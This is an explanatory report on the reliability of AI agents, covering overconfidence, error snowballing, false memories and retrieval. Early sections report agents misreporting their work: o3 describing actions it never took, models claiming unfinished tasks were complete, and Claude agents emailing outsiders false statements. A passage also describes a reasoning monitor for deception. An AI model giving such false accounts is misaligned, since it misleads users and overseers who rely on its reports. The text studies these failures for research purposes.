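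*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google results for about a quarter of unambiguous factual questions contained conflicting answers. Annotators who were asked why they chose one answer most often said that most of the results supported it. Others said that the source was trustworthy or that the answer fitted what they already knew, and fewer relied on the date. An agent with a search tool can often obtain the same information, but counting results is useful only if the pages are independent. Ten sites that copied one mistaken article provide no more evidence than the article itself.

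## What agents report about their own actions and chances of success

When an agent finishes a task, it usually sends the user a short account of what it did. Someone could check the account against the log of tool calls, but a user who delegated the work to save time may read only the account. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 described actions it had not taken and, in some conversations, claimed to have a laptop.

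### False reports of work

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the same problem in o3, along with invented past experiences and claims to have completed unfinished tasks. OpenAI calls this deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead. OpenAI suggests that deception comes from deceptive text in the training data and from reinforcement learning in which a fallible grader rewards a false claim of success. The laptop claim is easier to explain by training text, since a person given the same task could truthfully have mentioned a laptop. A fallible grader could reward a false report that all the tests pass.

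To measure the problem, OpenAI gave models questions from a chart benchmark called CharXiv without the charts, so any specific answer would be a confabulation. In other tests, the browsing tool returned only errors, or a coding task was impossible because of an obstacle such as missing network access. The table shows how often each model's responses were deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
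|---|---|---|
| Missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. The training tasks closely resembled the tests, as they included requests with missing content, tasks with disabled tools and coding jobs with an unresolvable obstacle. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of unanswerable and badly posed questions, the model abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The training may therefore have improved honesty about missing inputs and broken tools more than it improved abstention in general.

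OpenAI also ran a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning on a large sample of realistic conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in ordinary conversations than in that dataset, a larger share of the flags there will be false.

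According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, counting invented facts and overconfident answers as well as false reports of actions. This was slightly less often than GPT-5, but the model was more willing than its predecessors to answer questions about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the image is missing. Developers who need a fixed format can avoid this by including a value that means "no input received".

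All these deception rates depend heavily on how deception is defined. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that the rate on one impossible coding task dropped from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition. It is therefore safer to compare models under one definition than to compare rates from different laboratories.

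Agents' false statements can also reach people who never asked for an agent's help. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, partly to promote a benefits-screening tool one of them had built. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

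OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. The method could reveal some hidden failures, but the user would still depend on the model's own account.

### What users notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about agents. They used a language model to sort 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories. False accounts of the agent's own actions were the fourth most common category, at 10.3% of failures. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. In another 3.1% of failures, the agent was wrong about its tools. These errors can also understate an agent's abilities. For example,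 one agent told its user that it couldn't send email although it had access to Gmail.

These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks. People post about failures they notice and find annoying, and the eight Reddit communities were mostly about coding or running models. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, asking each about five of the categories. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.03). Of the 17 people asked about unwarranted certainty, 13 had experienced it, although it made up only 3.6% of the Reddit failures.

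The survey also found that users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. False reports of work are particularly hard to notice because they give the user a reason not to check. Users who never check the work will not mention the failure in a survey or complain about it online.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

A log can show whether an agent ran a test, but not whether untested code will work, so a user might ask for the probability that it will. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult test of software repair. The tasks required changes to an average of about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

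The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the attempt's steps. Afterwards, it saw the task and the finished patch (the set of code changes). In a second version of this final review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving a probability.

Each cell gives the average estimate, with the AUROC for separating successes from failures in brackets.

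| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| At 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Bug-seeking review afterwards | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
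| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In the ordinary review, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was more than twice its actual success rate. The Brier scores for estimates made before and after the work ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

The size of the gap depends partly on how hard the tasks are. An agent that estimated a 70% chance of success on every task would be badly overconfident on SWE-bench Pro but underconfident on a test where it succeeded 90% of the time. The low AUROCs are more troubling because a shift in average difficulty cannot explain them. They mean the estimates gave little help in choosing which patches to inspect.

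### Why a finished patch can mislead a reviewer

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those from the ordinary review, even though the reviewing agent had seen the patch and so had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch draws the reviewer's attention to whether the code looks reasonable and away from how hard the task is. Language models write code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, so looking reasonable is weak evidence of success.

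One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that it would be hard to find the exact name of the setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The reviewer that saw the patch judged the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

A bias towards their own work can't account for the models' overall pattern of overestimates. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, the estimates were too high in every combination of the two models. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

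The advantage of the earlier estimates is uncertain. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks and Claude on 27. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 afterwards (0.42 to 0.67). The difference is not statistically significant for any single model, but AUROC was higher before the work for every model, so the explanation is worth testing on more tasks.

### Doubt that carries little information

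The estimates made during the work fell steadily. For GPT and Claude, they fell by similar amounts whether or not the run later succeeded, so a drop in confidence was a poor sign that a run was in trouble. Claude's estimates dropped by 46 percentage points in successful runs and by 38 in failed ones. A developer who stopped Claude's runs after a large drop would therefore have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

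Kaddour and colleagues don't establish why this happens. Successful runs also contain failed commands and half-finished edits, and an agent reading a partial record may react to these without knowing which problems later steps will solve. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although its average estimate was still far too high.

Falling confidence can also become underconfidence. At 75% of the steps, Claude's average estimate was ten points below its success rate. The ordinary reviewer then estimated a 61% chance of success. It saw the finished patch but not the record of the work, so it missed the signs of difficulty that had lowered the earlier estimates.

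### Asking for bugs

The bug-seeking prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models. Among patches that failed, the share rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. One failed patch was meant to make the website Open Library return an additional book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and rated it 85% likely to work. The bug-seeking reviewer followed the data further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and rated the patch 25% likely to work.

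Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered the estimates for successful and failed patches to check whether it improved discrimination as well as calibration.

| Model | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the bug-seeking prompt only made the reviewer more pessimistic. Platt scaling is a standard method that uses known outcomes to make stated probabilities more accurate. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-seeking reviews. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would still be little help in predicting which of GPT's patches would work.

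For Gemini and Claude, the larger drop on failed patches suggests that the search found real faults. But there were so few successes that these differences could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The search cost about $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

Asking several models for an opinion is no substitute for this kind of scrutiny, because agreement among reviewers that share the same optimism adds little evidence. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When they reviewed the work for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

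### Growing confidence and nearly rational decisions

Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent for each estimate, whereas Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the model doing the work. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, after every tool call, asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

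The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. On tasks they went on to fail, their confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, and their AUROC later fell below its starting value. Several of these models recovered some of the loss when asked to reflect on the finished answer. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

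The studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the falling estimates in the later study. A working model rereads its own plans and earlier estimates, while an outside agent reads a record with instructions to look for signs of confusion. The timing also differs. Kaddour and colleagues took their estimates at fixed fractions of a run, when the work was always unfinished. When a model submitted its answer early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward, so their averages for later steps include more and more finished tasks. If models are most confident when they finish, this alone would raise the average.

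Confidence was high for finished work in both studies. In the later one, Claude's estimate rose from 17% near the end to 61% for the completed patch. The studies also used different models and tasks, and neither varied these factors one at a time. Asking a working model and an outside agent about the same runs would show how much the estimate depends on who gives it.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether stated confidence affects decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so accepting a contract paid off on average only when the chance of success was above 50%. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

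The models' decisions were consistent with their estimates. Each model accepted nearly all contracts above some level of confidence and declined nearly all below it, usually requiring more confidence than a pure profit-maximiser would. Losses therefore came mainly from estimates that were too high. After several contracts, with the results still in its context, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning almost nothing. Even the models that learned to be more selective still gave average estimates above 50%.

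Barkan and colleagues also calculated how much each model seemed to value each level of profit, and found that every model preferred more profit to less. This adds little evidence of rationality, because their equation gives that result for any acceptance threshold between 0% and 100%. The consistent thresholds are better evidence, though they may partly result from the reply format, in which the model wrote its probability immediately before its decision. The experiment also switched off extended reasoning, so it doesn't show how an agent would decide after longer deliberation.

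### Debaters, and a comparison with people

A debate with one winner can reveal overconfidence before the result is known, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In a coding task, an observer needs test results to know whether a high estimate is wrong. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten language models. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The average bet rose from 72.9 to 83.3, so the two sides' final bets added up to about 167 on average.

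Confidence rose even when a model debated an identical copy, from 64.1 to 75.2. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0 to 57.1. The order of events may have contributed, because a model placed each bet just after writing a new speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. Like the reviewer of a plausible patch, it had its own side's latest case without the strongest objections, though an ideal observer would allow for the missing reply.

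Prompting the models to consider how the opponent could win limited the rise to about three points, which resembles the effect of asking for bugs. But Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably decide who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves. The debates can therefore show that the two sides' combined confidence was too high, but not which debater misjudged its chances more. Prasad and Nguyen also told the models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, so the numbers may not be exact probabilities.

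People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn more from doing a task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and four chatbots estimated their scores on several tasks before and after attempting them. Trent Cash, the lead researcher, gives the example of a person who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15, and then typically estimates about 16. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had got 14.4 right.

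The study followed the chatbots over two years of updates, but all of them are now old. Its results also varied by task. An earlier presentation of the work, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), reported that ChatGPT was well calibrated when predicting American football games, while people were slightly underconfident. Neither was very good at telling which of their predictions were more likely to be right.

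## How an agent's errors reinforce themselves

A false statement made during a task can mislead the agent as well as the user, because the agent rereads its own output at every step. Suppose an agent cleaning a customer database wrongly writes in its notes, without checking, that the file contains no duplicates. Twenty steps later it reads this note, skips removing duplicates and computes a total that is too high. If the total looks wrong, the agent is less likely to suspect duplicates because of the note. It may then write down a false explanation that later steps also rely on.

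### A hundred steps at 99%

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, only about 37% of 100-step runs are free of errors, by the same arithmetic as for the 100 generated coin tosses. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate drops to *s*:

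*t* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step can complete a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9% reliability, the same success rate extends to 693 steps, so a small gain in reliability per step makes much longer tasks possible.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps after it. The share of runs without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only to runs that have already gone wrong, but the average number of errors in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. An agent that corrects its mistakes can succeed in more than 37% of its runs.

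### Snowballing within one answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that one error can lead to another in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

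After committing to a wrong answer, a language model can make further false claims that it could have recognised as false, which Zhang and colleagues call snowballing. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 were asked in separate sessions about the false claims they had used to support wrong answers, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct reply was "no" and a model that tends to answer "no" would reject many of the claims without recognising them as false.

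Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most errors. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Both models are now obsolete, and many current models reason by default before they answer.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers from newer open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer errors after a supported claim. The next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the 8B model, where the rate rose to about 50% after an unsupported claim.

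Unsupported claims might also cluster because a model knows less about some topics. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by checking answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but one answer can still cover easy and hard subjects. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model's probabilities to adjust a weaker model's word choices where the two disagreed sharply. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, though part of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

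The paper's title is misleading, because larger models were more reliable overall. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the 32B model. The paper also reports that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. A detector that relies on such disagreement is therefore more likely to miss the later errors.

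### Self-conditioning from step to step

Sinha and colleagues studied the same problem over many turns. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or stored knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, as would be expected from a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

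To test how mistakes affect later accuracy, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, as it did in smaller models.

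Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the same tendency that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text may treat a history of wrong answers as a pattern to continue.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have taught them to aim for the right result instead of the most likely continuation. Their written reasoning also did not refer to their earlier answers. In this task a model can recompute the total from the words it has received, but an agent's own note may be its only record of something it did an hour ago.

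The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models could reliably maintain a written counter that always went up by one.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in these tasks are correct.

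In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when it made no invalid moves, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of its history. Hard tasks cause more errors and are harder to complete, so this gap doesn't show that the errors lowered the success rate. The researchers therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. In other copies of the same runs, they inserted neutral text of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

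| Turns inserted | Failures, a quarter through | Neutral text, a quarter through | Failures, halfway | Neutral text, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Adding failed turns to an agent's history, each showing an invalid action followed by an error message, lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text did. With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the longer history. The inserted text contained no false claims, so even an accurate record of failure can make later steps worse.

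Seeing a tool call fail can make a small model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the model saw it fail to 0.54 afterward. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it. Whether much larger models do the same is unknown.

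Agents don't always get worse after an error. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. Runs with an early recovery may have been easier, so these figures don't prove that the agents learned from the first error. *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors in a survival game but struggled when no error message prompted them to act. A false note in an agent's memory usually produces no error message.

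### False memories of a task

Some agents carry notes from one attempt to the next. In Reflexion, for example, an agent that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined existing logs of a Reflexion agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

In one task, an agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections it wrote were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulator restated the task at the start of every attempt, but the agent kept following its reflections. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, by analogy with people who mistake something they imagined for something they observed.

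To find such cases in logs, they defined a reflection repetition rate:

repetition rate = reflections at least 85% similar to an earlier one ÷ (all reflections − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because the first reflection has nothing to repeat. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four nearly copy earlier ones, the rate is 0.75. The rate measures repetition rather than truth, so an agent that keeps repeating a correct diagnosis also has a high rate.

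Of the 50 tasks that required at least one reflection, 16 had a repetition rate of 0.5 or more. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the right object. Dixit and colleagues counted every such reflection as a confabulation, although a vague reflection could omit the object without being false.

To test whether the memories caused the failures, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of the tasks on its first attempt, although they had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts. The experiment therefore shows harm from memory in only two tasks.

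Even this comparison is uncertain, because the paper's accounts of the original runs conflict. Dixit and colleagues state that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but their results list solutions to 12 of them in nine attempts or fewer. If the list is right, the agent originally solved ten tasks with poor memories, then failed those same tasks when it was rerun without memories. Some other difference between the original runs and the reruns might then explain the results.

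Dixit and colleagues next changed how the agent learned about its failures. A program searched the log for repeated actions and actions that had received the reply "Nothing happens", then listed them in the prompt for the next reflection. The right object then appeared in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the average repetition rate dropped from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task and asked the agent to name exact objects, which could explain part of the improvement. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

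GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, but solved only two of the tasks. On one task it made a different error, sending parts of its written plan to the simulator as if they were commands. Both models are old, so the tomato case shows how a false memory can persist but not how often this happens in current agents.

### Looking for confirmation

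An agent can also preserve a false belief by choosing tests that don't distinguish it from the truth. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. But the actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8, 10, 12 fits both rules. The test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds between them. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

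Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar task with various hidden rules and 45 rounds of guesses and tests. All eleven models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, ran more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, only about one test in eight contradicted its guess (a ratio of 0.14 contradictory tests to each fitting one). Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that ran a larger share of contradictory tests tended to do better.

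The ratio isn't a complete measure of good testing. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a test that fits the guess can still disprove it if the hidden rule is narrower. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", trying 1, 5, 9 exposes the mistake. The hidden rules in their study were generally broad, which makes tests that don't fit the guess more useful. All three Qwen3 models also succeeded more often with reasoning switched on, even though their ratios fell, so seeking disproof isn't the only thing that helps.

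Agents doing research show a looser form of this bias. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) asked agents to improve on the baseline methods from five machine-learning papers. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the baseline in only 1 of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the original paper's solution.

In another run, the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had made several optimistic statements like this after changing code or starting a job, without waiting for results. Garikaparthi and colleagues observed that when results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or training length and did not question the method.

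A Claude Code agent spent hours waiting for a training job that had crashed. The log file had stopped changing at 12:57 pm, and the agent checked it at least six times that evening. It noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, but decided that the computer might be delaying output and took an increase in memory use as a sign of progress. This example comes from a close reading of more than 35 runs, and the paper doesn't report how often such reasoning occurred.

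### Clearing the memory

The simplest remedy is to delete the failed attempt and start again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, supports this with a model in which the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and every later one, made with the failures still in the context, succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

One coding agent solved 76.1% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang fits the formula to these figures and finds that *p*₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds after a failed one, is 11.3%. If each attempt takes eight steps, the agent's error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure.

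This estimate depends on a single published score, and the low success rate of later attempts has a simpler explanation, which is that the bugs left after a first attempt are mostly the hard ones. Yang's own comparison shows how large this effect can be. Another agent started afresh on each attempt, so old failures in its context couldn't have affected later attempts. It solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if each attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success.

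Experiments that remove earlier turns from an agent's context give mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns helped in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, where the model needs only the last total and the next word. Wang and colleagues found that deleting one failed action raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. But in Gumaan's experiments, agents repeated the exact failed call 2.6 times as often when it was deleted as when it was kept, and task success did not change. Deleting the call restored the context that had produced it, and a model that always picks the most likely token will then write the same call again. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports that a fresh context changed how agents failed but did not improve their success.

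Training an agent to make fewer errors reduces the need to delete them from its history. Wang and colleagues added a reward for the share of tool calls that ran without an error. Compared with rewarding task success alone, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld from 31.2% to 41.2%, and the share of failure text in its history fell from 8.7% to 2.8%.

### Keeping a better record

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared clearing the agent's memory with several ways of keeping it. The researchers took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs in Python programs and retried each one from the original code under five conditions. The last column shows how many successful fixes failed other tests that the official fix passes.

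| What the agent received | Fixed the bug | Failed other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the failed attempt | 29.8% | 3 of 54 |
| Transcript of the attempt | 39.2% | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 3 of 67 |
| Test results extracted by a program | 35.4% | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and test results | 39.8% | 16 of 72 |

Agents with any form of memory did better than agents with none, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Agents given the lesson did no better than those given the transcript it summarised, although writing the lesson required an extra call to the model. Agents more often produced fixes that failed other tests when they had seen the earlier test results, perhaps because they wrote code to satisfy the earlier tests.

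The lessons were much better grounded than the reflections about the tomato. About 93% named a file that the official fix changes, and only 3.9% mentioned a test or error that wasn't in the record. Ye and colleagues didn't check whether the diagnoses were correct. GPT-5.4 mini is a newer model, and it had also read test output showing what had failed, whereas the ALFWorld agent had often seen only "Nothing happens".

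Dixit and colleagues think it matters whether feedback shows an agent what failed or only that it failed. In the Reflexion logs, the repetition rate was 0.5 or more in 32% of the ALFWorld tasks and 82% of the WebShop tasks they analysed, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. The figure was 17% (4 of 23) on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests that identify the failing case. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, so feedback may not explain the gap. When the researchers added extracted test failures to the prompts for those four problems, the agent solved two of them, the same number as before.

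Gumaan used a program to replace the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong, which kept the diagnosis without the text that the model might copy. This removed 76% of the increase in the probability of repeating the call and stopped exact repeats. The description resembles the failure list that Dixit and colleagues used, since in both cases a program, rather than the model, determines what the record contains.

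Recording where each memory came from would go further. An entry might read "observed at step 14: the drawer is empty" or "guessed at step 15: the mug is in the kitchen". The first entry would link to the tool result, and the agent could later treat the second as something to check. None of these experiments tested such labels. The closest test used another prompt from Dixit and colleagues, which required the agent to quote the exact action that failed and the simulator's reply before writing a new plan. With this prompt, the agent solved the same two tasks as it did with no memory, so quoting the record seems to have prevented the harm without adding a benefit.

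### Instructions to seek disproof

Better records don't help an agent that never looks for contrary evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. The first was to take a property of the last test and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second was to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Average success rose from 42% to about 56% among the six models with extended reasoning. Among the five without it, the first instruction raised success from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

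A general instruction to check or avoid errors is less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total in every turn. This helped some models at first, but it used up their context sooner, and some made new arithmetic errors while checking. In Gumaan's experiments, telling small models not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition, perhaps because the call was still in the context for them to copy. By contrast, the instruction to think in opposites makes the model run a new test whose result it doesn't control.

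Training can make a model keep thinking in opposites without being instructed to. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced in the number game when given that instruction. They then gave it problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and allowed up to five retries after a wrong answer, with its failed attempts still in the context. The trained model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original. A 32B model improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. In both cases the researchers told the model when its answer was wrong. The ResearchGym agent that scored about 17 had to discover its error itself, which it could have done by comparing its score with the baseline.

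## Retrieval and grounding in sources

An agent doesn't have to answer from its model's stored knowledge. It can search the web or a company's files and answer from what it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Patrick Lewis and colleagues (2020). Their system searched Wikipedia for passages related to a question and weighted each passage by how well it matched:

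P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and gives an answer a probability of 0.9, and another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.2. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The weights measure only relevance, so a false passage that closely matches the question can determine the answer. In most current systems, the model instead reads all the passages in one prompt, and no formula sets how much each one counts.

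### From question to citation

Before an agent can ground an answer in sources, it may have to decide whether to search at all. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If the same traces also make an agent skip the search, it will do so for facts it badly needs to look up.

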